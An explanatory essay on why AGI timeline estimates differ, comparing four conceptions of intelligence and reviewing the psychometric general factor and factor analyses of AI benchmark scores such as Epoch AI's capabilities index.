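# Conceptions of intelligence behind AGI timeline estimates

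## What are people disagreeing about when they give different dates for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, unlike narrow systems, such as a chess program or the speech recognition on a phone, which do one job. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters usually give either a median year, by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist, or the probability that it will exist by a given year. Timelines from well-informed people differ by decades, even though most of these people have seen the same results, and a few researchers think AGI has already arrived.

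Many of those results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models to compare them with one another and track progress over time. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to international law. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered about 44 percent correctly. By 2024 several models scored above 86 percent, close to human experts' score of about 90 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives these figures. Language models drafted most of the report's text, which its authors then checked. How much closer to AGI people think that rise brought AI models depends on what they take intelligence to be.

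### How the goal changed

In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the history of the dispute. The founders of AI research wanted to build machines with the general intelligence of people and expected to succeed soon. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with human-level general intelligence in three to eight years. His examples of what it would do included reading Shakespeare and greasing a car.

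For decades afterwards, only narrow systems worked, and the term AGI grew out of impatience with them. Mark Gubrud was the first to use it, in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper he co-authored.

Researchers found it much easier to beat people at chess than to build a robot that folds laundry, and Mitchell describes how they later narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asks for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. OpenAI's charter asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Mitchell reads "most" as a way to exclude physical work. The coffee test, however, usually credited to Apple's co-founder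 Steve Wozniak, still requires a machine to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a taxonomy of AGI definitions, objects that DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework left out physical tasks without giving a reason, and treats any such choice as a judgement about which work is valuable.

A forecaster who drops laundry from the definition of AGI gets an earlier date without expecting machines to improve any faster. Such effects can be large. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Machines that could do the first would seem able to do the second. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, which they take full automation to require, and partly to the wording of the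 questions.

### Target, distance and rate

Any date for AGI depends on what counts as AGI, how we measure the distance left to it, and how fast AI models cover that distance, though a forecaster may leave one of these unstated.

A worked case makes this concrete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In October 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, gave two doubling times from METR's work: seven months over the whole record, and four months for 2024 and 2025 alone. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, at nearly five hours for tasks that it completes half the time. That reading is old by now, but it will do for the arithmetic. Suppose that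 the target is a task of one working month, about 170 hours. Then

months left = log₂(target length ÷ present length) × doubling time

Getting from 5 hours to 170 takes about 5.1 doublings, which would be complete by the end of 2028 if each takes seven months, or by August 2027 if each takes four. If the target is a working year, about 2,000 hours, it takes 8.6 doublings and the dates become the end of 2030 and late 2028.

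Everyone who puts the same inputs into that formula gets the same answer, so the interesting disagreement is about whether progress on the tasks METR measured leads to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that METR's trend came from software tasks, where a test can immediately show whether the work is right. Someone who thinks AGI has to cope with conflicting feedback from colleagues, or load a dishwasher, will not accept that 5.1 doublings on software tasks, or any number of them, would be enough. Sarma and colleagues distinguish doubts about whether the present trend will continue from doubts about whether it leads to AGI.

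A conception of intelligence bears on the second worry. It determines what a machine has to match (the target) and which observations count as being closer to it (the distance). It often determines the rate as well, because it determines which past gains were progress. If a developer adds a vast store of exam papers to a model's training data and the model's exam score doubles, a person who takes intelligence to consist of skills records a large gain. A person who takes it to be speed of learning may record no gain, and so will calculate a slower past rate and a later date from the same data.

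### Four conceptions of intelligence

On the single-factor view, one underlying ability drives performance on most tasks, and scale, meaning more computing power and data in training, raises it. The idea has a precedent in psychology. As *Scientific American*'s *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains, people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, or g. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a typical proponent of at least the part about scale, and has written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. People who hold this view look at scaling laws (the regular fall in a model's prediction error as developers add computing power and data) and at scores that rise together on unrelated benchmarks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google bases a version of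 the argument on language. He told *Scientific American*, for its September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a model has to acquire a great deal of knowledge about the world to predict the next word well, and that the range of things one can ask of it then becomes open-ended.

The skill-bundle view is that intelligence is many separate abilities, each of which somebody has to build. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She adds that abilities can conflict: young children's fast-changing minds help them learn quickly but also make them poor long-term planners. On this view, the relevant evidence is a profile of abilities rather than a single score. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge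 of one's own thinking) and social cognition. For each faculty, they would measure what share of a sample of adults with at least a secondary education the AI system outperforms. They expect that a system below the median person on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work, however high it scores on the other nine.

François Chollet set out the learning-efficiency view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors (what it knows or has built in before it meets a task) and its experience into new skills, and he treats skill as only the output. He therefore wants tests that control for both priors and experience. The relevant evidence is performance on unfamiliar problems and the number of examples or attempts the system needed. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term AGI early on, similarly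 complains that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. In his view, it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn better.

The embodied view is that intelligence depends on perceiving, predicting and acting in the physical world. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate at New York University, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack sensory grounding, the capacity to plan, and a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Mitchell reports that many who study biological intelligence also doubt that a disembodied machine could capture the "cognitive" part of intelligence without the rest, since so much of human thought draws on bodily and emotional experience. People who hold this view pay attention to robots, prediction from video, and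 everyday chores.

### What a system can do and what it can learn to do

Two students both score 90 percent on an exam, one after working through a million past papers and the other after working through ten. If the examiners then change the syllabus, the second student will need about ten new papers to prepare, while the first may need another million, which nobody has written yet.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, divide definitions of AGI into those that require AI to do tasks out of the box and those that require it to be able to learn them. OpenAI's definition is in the first group and Chollet's is in the second. The definition in Goertzel's book included both requirements: systems had to solve a variety of complex problems and also learn to solve new ones that they did not know about when they were built.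 Most well-known benchmarks measure only what a system can do out of the box. Mitchell objects to giving AI models the bar exam because a pass does not distinguish a model that repeats its training data from one that has learned flexibly, whereas examiners can assume a good deal about how a human candidate was able to pass.

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the second kind of definition partly because it comes with a measure, the speed of adaptation to a new task, whereas defining AGI by performance requires testing against an ever-growing list of tasks. This advantage seems smaller than they suggest, because a tester still has to choose the new tasks, and a different choice may give a different speed. Burnell and colleagues take a position between the two, making learning one of their ten faculties.

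An employer who wants a job done does not care how many examples an AI system needed to learn it. If developers can supply a million examples of every job worth automating, slow learning only adds expense and need not delay AGI in OpenAI's sense by much. If a large share of valuable work has few examples to copy, or keeps changing, slow learning is an obstacle that more training on old examples will not remove. Which of these is true is an empirical question, and people still disagree about it.

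### Why the dispute is more than verbal

Part of the dispute is about words. In 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Much the same happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego had already argued in *Nature* that generally intelligent systems exist "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial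 General Intelligence Here?*).

Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement over dates. Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even among people who share a definition and the same information, sometimes within one organisation. Hastings-Woodhouse shows that the benchmark record supports two readings. Some people think little is left to do because models are quickly reaching the ceiling of one test after another. Others think that benchmarks cover what is easy to measure, that developers are good at improving whatever they can measure, and that the hard part has barely begun. The two groups have different expectations about transfer (improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another), performance on new tasks, and which abilities will come last.

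| View | Training on one kind of task | A task unlike any in training | What comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-factor | Raises scores on most other tasks | A model that is strong elsewhere does well here too | No particular ability; they rise together |
| Skill-bundle | Helps closely related skills and little else | Success depends on whether the component skills already exist | Whatever developers have neglected or do not know how to build |
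| Learning-efficiency | Helps on tasks close to the training material | Scores fall, unless the model has become a better learner | Picking up unfamiliar work from a few examples |
| Embodied | Training on text does little for physical tasks | Failure where the task turns on physical cause and effect | Seeing, moving and handling objects |

The last column matters a great deal for dates. If AGI has to cover the whole range of tasks, it arrives only when the slowest ability reaches the human level. When abilities rise together, the slowest stays close to the average, and a forecaster can safely extrapolate the average. But if one ability hardly improves while the average climbs towards the human level, the same extrapolation gives a date that is much too early.

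Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence on whether scaling is enough will be how the next, much larger models perform on tasks that are really new to them. But they concede that nobody can reliably tell real generalisation from a sophisticated blend of things already seen. So even when a model scores well on a supposedly new task, people can still disagree about how new the task was.

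People's actual positions are also more complicated than these four views. Legg helped write the ten-faculty profile, which is clearly a skill-bundle measure, yet he gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 in an interview that Mitchell links to. He may simply expect developers to fill in the missing faculties quickly. LeCun belongs under two headings because he co-authored the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which makes speed of adaptation the goal and recommends world models as a means to it. The same paper disputes whether people are general. According to Mitchell, most cognitive scientists think of intelligence as a combination of general and specialised capabilities, which does not exactly fit either of the first two views. Someone could also believe that one factor drives everything a person does at a desk and that physical work needs something else. They would then have two dates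 for AGI, and would report one or the other depending on whether the definition in use includes physical work.

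## What does the general factor in human intelligence tests show?

The central idea of the single-factor view comes from research on people, which began with schoolchildren. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) ranked pupils by their school marks and by how finely they could tell two musical tones apart. He measured how far the rankings agreed using a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores line up perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. *The g Factor* (Jensen, 1998), a book-length defence of Spearman's idea, gives an example in which 100 people attempt two test items. Of these, 35 pass both, 41 fail both and 24 pass only one, which gives a correlation of 0.52.

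Spearman's best data came from 33 boys at a preparatory school. He dropped the eleven who had no music lessons, because practice sharpens the ear for pitch, and adjusted the class places for age. The remaining 22 boys gave these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
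| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and the average is about 0.61. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman also noticed that the correlations fall fairly steadily from left to right and from top to bottom, as one would expect if all six rankings depended on a single quantity. The correlation between two subjects would then be the product of their correlations with that quantity, so the ratio between two subjects' correlations with a third should be the same whichever third subject is used. French correlates with Classics 1.06 times as strongly as English does, and the ratio is 1.05 for mathematics, 1.20 for pitch and 1.12 for music. These ratios are close for a sample of 22 boys, though not identical. Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental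 function (or group of functions)", and that each also has an element of its own.

This was weak evidence for such a large claim. Spearman raised his correlations to allow for measurement error, and one came out at 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1. He also had to explain away a study at Columbia University, where students' marks and their scores on laboratory tests had an average correlation of only 0.06. He objected that Columbia had rushed through twenty-two tests in forty-five minutes. But the positive manifold has held up very well since. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, count hundreds of studies that found it and call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology, even though they reject Spearman's explanation.

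### How a first factor comes out of the correlations

Suppose that three tests all correlate with one another at 0.6, about the average in Spearman's table. A statistician first puts each test on a standard scale on which its scores have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores spread), so the total for the three tests is 3. The next step is to look for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win. The three tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, and the variance of the weighted sum is

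λ₁ = 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.6 = 2.2

This weighted sum is the first principal component, and 2.2 is its eigenvalue. It accounts for 2.2 ÷ 3, or 73 percent, of the total variance. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.4 each.

The 73 percent is high partly because there are only three tests. With k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k, so even three unrelated tests would give it 33 percent. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.6 would give it 63 percent. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates out the variance unique to each test, and its single factor would account for 60 percent of the total variance in the three-test example.

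The general factor, g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in batteries of human tests, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. For example, it would account for 46 percent in a battery of ten tests with an average correlation of 0.4. g therefore leaves about half of the variation in people's scores unexplained. But it depends little on which tests are used. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) of the Santa Fe Institute cites work in which factors from independently built batteries correlated above 0.95.

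Kovacs and Conway point out that the general factor is a mathematical consequence of the positive correlations between tests. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, one can extract a general factor with which every test correlates positively. The factor therefore does not explain why the correlations are positive, which remains an open question.

### Broad and narrow abilities

Spearman's scheme, with one general factor and a separate element for each test, was too simple. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, the task of picturing an object from another angle. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed a set of independent "primary mental abilities" with no general factor above them. These abilities also proved to be correlated, so psychologists eventually adopted a hierarchy.

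The standard version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. Narrow abilities, such as memory span, are at the bottom. They group into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual or auditory processing. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, so g is at the top. Krakauer notes that some AI researchers have since based a definition of AGI on this list of abilities.

The most important distinction among the broad abilities is between fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems where learned facts help little. Raven's Progressive Matrices tests it by asking people to work out the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Crystallized ability is what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. The two correlate, but fluid ability is much closer to g. Someone who holds the learning-efficiency view would be more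 interested in something like fluid ability, while a benchmark made of exam questions largely tests crystallized ability.

Conway and colleagues warn that people often mistake the CHC model for a theory of how the mind works. The model is a well-supported description of which test scores correlate, and people who fully accept it can still disagree completely about why the scores correlate.

### What makes the correlations positive

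Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical factor, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes people's scores to rise and fall together. Hardly anyone disputes the statistical factor. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with temperature and an economic index. A factor analysis of readings from mediocre thermometers in many places yields temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated numbers, but nobody thinks it makes companies profitable. The argument is over whether g is more like temperature or more like the index.

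Spearman came to think of g as something like temperature, and described it as a kind of mental energy. Jensen proposed that g reflects the speed of mental operations, which would affect every mental process at once, and denied that it is itself a process such as memory or learning. Hans Eysenck suggested that it reflects the efficiency of transmission between nerve cells. Such proposals have had limited success. Kovacs and Conway regard the integrity of the brain's white matter, the wiring between regions, as a promising candidate, but it accounts for only about 10 percent of the variance in g.

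Critics of g also point out that a brain injury can ruin a person's spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or do the reverse, which should not happen if the person used one general ability for both. Defenders of g can reply that injuries damage the narrower abilities lower in the hierarchy. This reply seems reasonable if g is something like speed, which has no single location in the brain, but it does little to support the idea that g is a single faculty.

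The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations need no common cause at all. He supposed that the mind contains a large number of independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Say there are 100 elements, a person's strength in one tells us nothing about their strength in another, and a test score is the sum of the 50 elements that the test happens to use. Two such tests will share about 25 elements, so

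correlation = shared elements ÷ elements per test = 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5

The overlap varies because the draws are random, but the great majority of pairs share 20 to 30 elements and correlate at 0.4 to 0.6. If we build ten such tests, the first component accounts for about 55 percent of the variance, which is within the range found in human test batteries. A given element has a 1 in 1,024 chance of entering all ten tests, so most such batteries contain no element that every test uses. We could still call the total of someone's 100 elements their g, and it would predict their scores quite well, but it would be an index summarizing many elements.

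Thomson never said what the bonds were, and random sampling does not produce the clusters of the CHC hierarchy. Jensen and Eysenck also objected that some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, even though a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that these findings are robust.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory revises Thomson's idea by treating the elements as psychological processes. Some are specific to a domain, such as spatial or verbal material, while others are executive processes, which control attention and keep a goal in mind. Tests of all kinds draw on executive processes, but no single executive process is used in every item. Tests in the same domain share additional processes, which explains the clusters.

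The theory also includes a bottleneck. In its mathematical form, the probability of answering an item correctly is the product of the probabilities of coping with each domain the item involves. Someone with a 0.9 chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 0.4 chance of managing the executive part has a 0.36 chance of solving it, and perfect spatial ability would only raise this to 0.40. Weak executive processes therefore limit scores on nearly all tests. But Conway and colleagues concede that nobody has yet established which executive processes these are. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one.

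Van der Maas and colleagues favour a different explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to pick up new words. They borrow their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it grow, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The limits are uncorrelated, so the model has no built-in general factor.

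If two abilities help each other equally, by an amount c, they stop growing when x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁. Each ability's final level then depends partly on the other's limit, and if the limits vary equally from person to person, the abilities correlate at 2c ÷ (1 + c²). If c is one third, the correlation is 0.6, the same as in the three-test example. Gilles Gignac objected that g seems stable from about the age of three, whereas under mutualism, correlations should be weaker in young children. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed his main premise.

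More test scores of the usual kind will not settle which explanation of g is right, because mathematicians have shown that a sampling model and a common cause can fit the same correlations equally well. A simple version of mutualism also implies exactly the same pattern as a single factor. Van der Maas and colleagues think all three explanations may be partly true. g is therefore a weak precedent for the claim that scale raises one underlying ability in machines. If Jensen was right about speed, at least one kind of mind has a single property that improves all its abilities, whereas on Thomson's account the same correlations come from many parts, each of which might need separate improvement.

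### Differences between people and the abilities they share

Even if g has a single cause, that cause need not be what makes people intelligent. Correlations come from differences between people, so an ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree does not affect them. If everyone taking a written test can read equally well, reading contributes nothing to g, but a machine that could not read would fail the test. Kovacs and Conway argue that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have cognitive abilities but no g, because there would be nobody to differ from. Jensen agreed that researchers could discover a mental process by observing one person, but would have to observe many people to discover a factor.

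AGI, as most people define it, has to match the abilities that people share, and g does not describe most of these. Van der Maas and colleagues observe that a theory of why some people play chess better than others may not explain how anyone plays chess. Jensen wanted psychologists to give up the word "intelligence". He recalled a 1921 symposium at which fourteen psychologists gave fourteen definitions of it, after which Spearman dismissed the word as "a mere vocal sound".

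Correlations also don't show how high or low the scores are. If we take 40 points off everyone's score on one of the three tests above, the correlations all stay at 0.6 and the first component still accounts for 73 percent of the variance. So a group of machines could have a strong general factor even if all of them were hopeless at the same task. This is a serious limitation for anyone who thinks AGI has to wait for the slowest ability to develop.

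Abilities that correlate at one time need not rise together over the years. Average IQ scores climbed for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 points per generation on tests of fluid reasoning such as Raven's matrices, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. A forecaster who relied on the correlation between these tests to predict vocabulary gains from those on Raven's would have greatly overestimated them. The forecast would have been wrong even if, as some defenders of g argue, the Flynn effect is independent of g.

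The human research offers a method for checking whether abilities go together, and it justifies guessing at one of a person's abilities from another. An employer who hears that an applicant did well in a law exam can reasonably expect her to be better than average at mathematics too. That expectation depends on correlations among people, and it may not hold even for an unusual group of them. Spearman thought the Columbia correlations were low partly because university students are a selected group who differ less from one another. Making the same guess about a language model would require correlations among language models, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

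## Do AI models have a general factor too?

AI models have a general factor in the statistical sense. A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, and in most studies a single factor accounts for more of the variation in models' scores than g does in people's. Researchers use the same factor and component analyses as psychologists, treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. But unlike people, AI models are built by companies that try to make each one better than the last at whatever customers want, so scores could rise together even if no single ability lies behind them.

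### The first factor analyses

The earliest study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language tests. Most of the models, such as GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, came from the years just before ChatGPT. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three factors together accounted for 82 percent of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means plain next-word prediction. The factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in the CHC model of human abilities.

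The sample was only 29 AI models, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Two InstructGPT models scored more than three standard deviations above the average on reasoning, while no other model scored much more than one above it. Those two models account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the published reasoning scores, so the reasoning factor may largely reflect what OpenAI did to them. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, found much the same factors, but it used the same AI models.

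Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591, since many of the rest were close copies of one another. Their twelve tests included school arithmetic, sentence completion and several groups of MMLU questions. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four broad abilities below it, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

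Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions. Longer tests measure more precisely, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow. It had no spatial tests, and its three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test counted three times.

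Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill a model has picked up from its training data. Gignac had argued elsewhere that there was more evidence for achievement. Their twelve tests could not settle this because none measured fluid ability well.

### Newer results

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. They decided how many factors to keep using parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real data with those that random data of the same size would produce. Only one factor passed, and it accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Each benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

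They concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, so they gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks. But a picture version of Raven's matrices, which in people test the broad ability closest to g, correlated with that average at only 0.09. This would be an important difference from people if it held up, but with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

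Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between how pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories, such as maths and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore typically predicts its rank in another category almost as well as its rank on another test in the same category. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

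Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post published after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, reports a component analysis of a broader set of benchmarks, including a factory-building game and tests of video understanding and computer use. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar, as expected of a general factor. The lower share is probably due to the greater variety of tests and Epoch AI's exclusion of benchmarks from before 2023.

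The second component was much smaller, and only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models score high on it if they are better at operating a computer and doing office tasks than their general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

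Krakauer looked at whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half the possible scores were missing. He ran a separate component analysis for each period on four of the benchmarks: MMLU, school arithmetic, competition maths and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
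|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. Until early 2024, developers mostly took the same approach, training larger models on more text. They then began to add long chains of reasoning, tools, and training aimed at code. The table is weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be right. The last period has only four models, which Krakauer himself says is too few to test. Four models can produce at most three components, so even random scores would often put more than half of the variance in the first one. The earlier fall, from 0.90 to 0.73, compares eight models with seven, and chance could easily produce a gap that large for any one pair of benchmarks.

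Ceiling effects may also have lowered the later correlations. Once most models score above 90 percent on school arithmetic, the remaining differences are largely noise, which does not correlate with scores on other tests. Wherever Krakauer had enough models to test for a second factor, he did not find a significant one.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can only compare models for a short time, because their scores cluster near zero when it is too hard for them and near 100 percent when it is too easy. Epoch AI therefore combines about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have taken different exams.

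Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. A benchmark also has a slope, s, which is how steeply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. If we ignore marks gained by guessing, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores close to 0, a model at that difficulty scores 50 percent, and a model far above it scores close to 100 percent.

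The curve makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, so a model scores 12 percent if it is 10 points below a benchmark's difficulty and 88 percent if it is 10 points above. The oldest model scores 12 percent on the easier benchmark. A newer one scores 88 percent on that benchmark and 12 percent on the harder one, and the newest scores 88 percent on the harder one. Each model is 20 points above the one before, so the newest is 40 points above the oldest, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

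Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, looking for the values that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds Bayesian modelling, which shows how uncertain the estimates are. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The method doesn't use release dates or computing power, so Epoch AI did not build in the ECI's rise over time.

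The method, however, assumes a single dimension. It would give each model one number even if the model's abilities were unrelated, so the existence of the ECI is no evidence for a general factor. The evidence is how well the number predicts individual scores, which Epoch AI reports it does very well. The ECI's median correlation with the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison is 0.90 and the lowest is 0.46, although this is partly circular because those benchmarks go into the index. Epoch AI calls the assumption of one number "over-simplified". A highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates four abilities instead of one.

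### How separate abilities could produce the same factor

Suppose that maths, coding and other abilities are completely separate, so that among models released in the same month, skill at one tells us nothing about skill at another. Suppose also that developers improve every ability from year to year. In a sample that covers several years, old models will be bad at everything and new models good at everything. If release date accounts for 60 percent of the variance in each benchmark, any two benchmarks will correlate at 0.6. With five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance will be

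(1 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 5 = 68 percent

That is more than g accounts for in a typical human test battery, and here it comes entirely from the calendar.

The 60 percent is realistic, since release date accounts for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in each of the five benchmarks in Krakauer's data. He removed this trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. If the abilities were otherwise separate, the first component's share of the variance should have fallen to about 20 percent, or to 40 percent at most after allowing for noise in a sample of 19 models. It fell only from 90 to 77 percent. So mixing old and new models inflates the factor, but something else must produce most of it.

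Model size is one possible explanation for the general factor. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult benchmark. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. However, controlling for that number only reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the correlation remains unexplained.

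Kearns also fitted a model that includes size and treats scores as an S-shaped function of ability, as the ECI does. This produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Nearly the same three factors appeared when Kearns used the curve without including size, so the curve seems to be responsible. A study can therefore find one dominant factor or two large ones depending on whether the analyst assumes that scores follow a straight line or a curve.

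If scale raises one underlying ability, a general factor should follow scale, so people who hold the single-factor view need not remove the effect of model size from the data. But scale could also raise many separate abilities, if a larger model has room for more of them.

Training data could have a similar effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Training a model on more of this text usually includes more law, code and chemistry, so its scores can improve in all three even if nothing it learns about law helps with chemistry. This is close to Thomson's sampling theory, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of elements.

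Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch. A rich company can pay for good training data in maths, coding and science, while a poor one may not be able to afford much in any of them. Differences in budget then have the same effect as differences in release date, but removing the time trend doesn't remove this effect, because budgets differ even among models released in the same month.

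Missing scores are another problem. Krakauer's main analysis included only the 19 of his 39 models that had scores on all five benchmarks. Epoch AI instead filled each gap using the five most similar models. This assumes that models similar on some benchmarks are similar on others, which is close to what the analysis is meant to find out. It therefore probably makes the first component look somewhat larger than it is.

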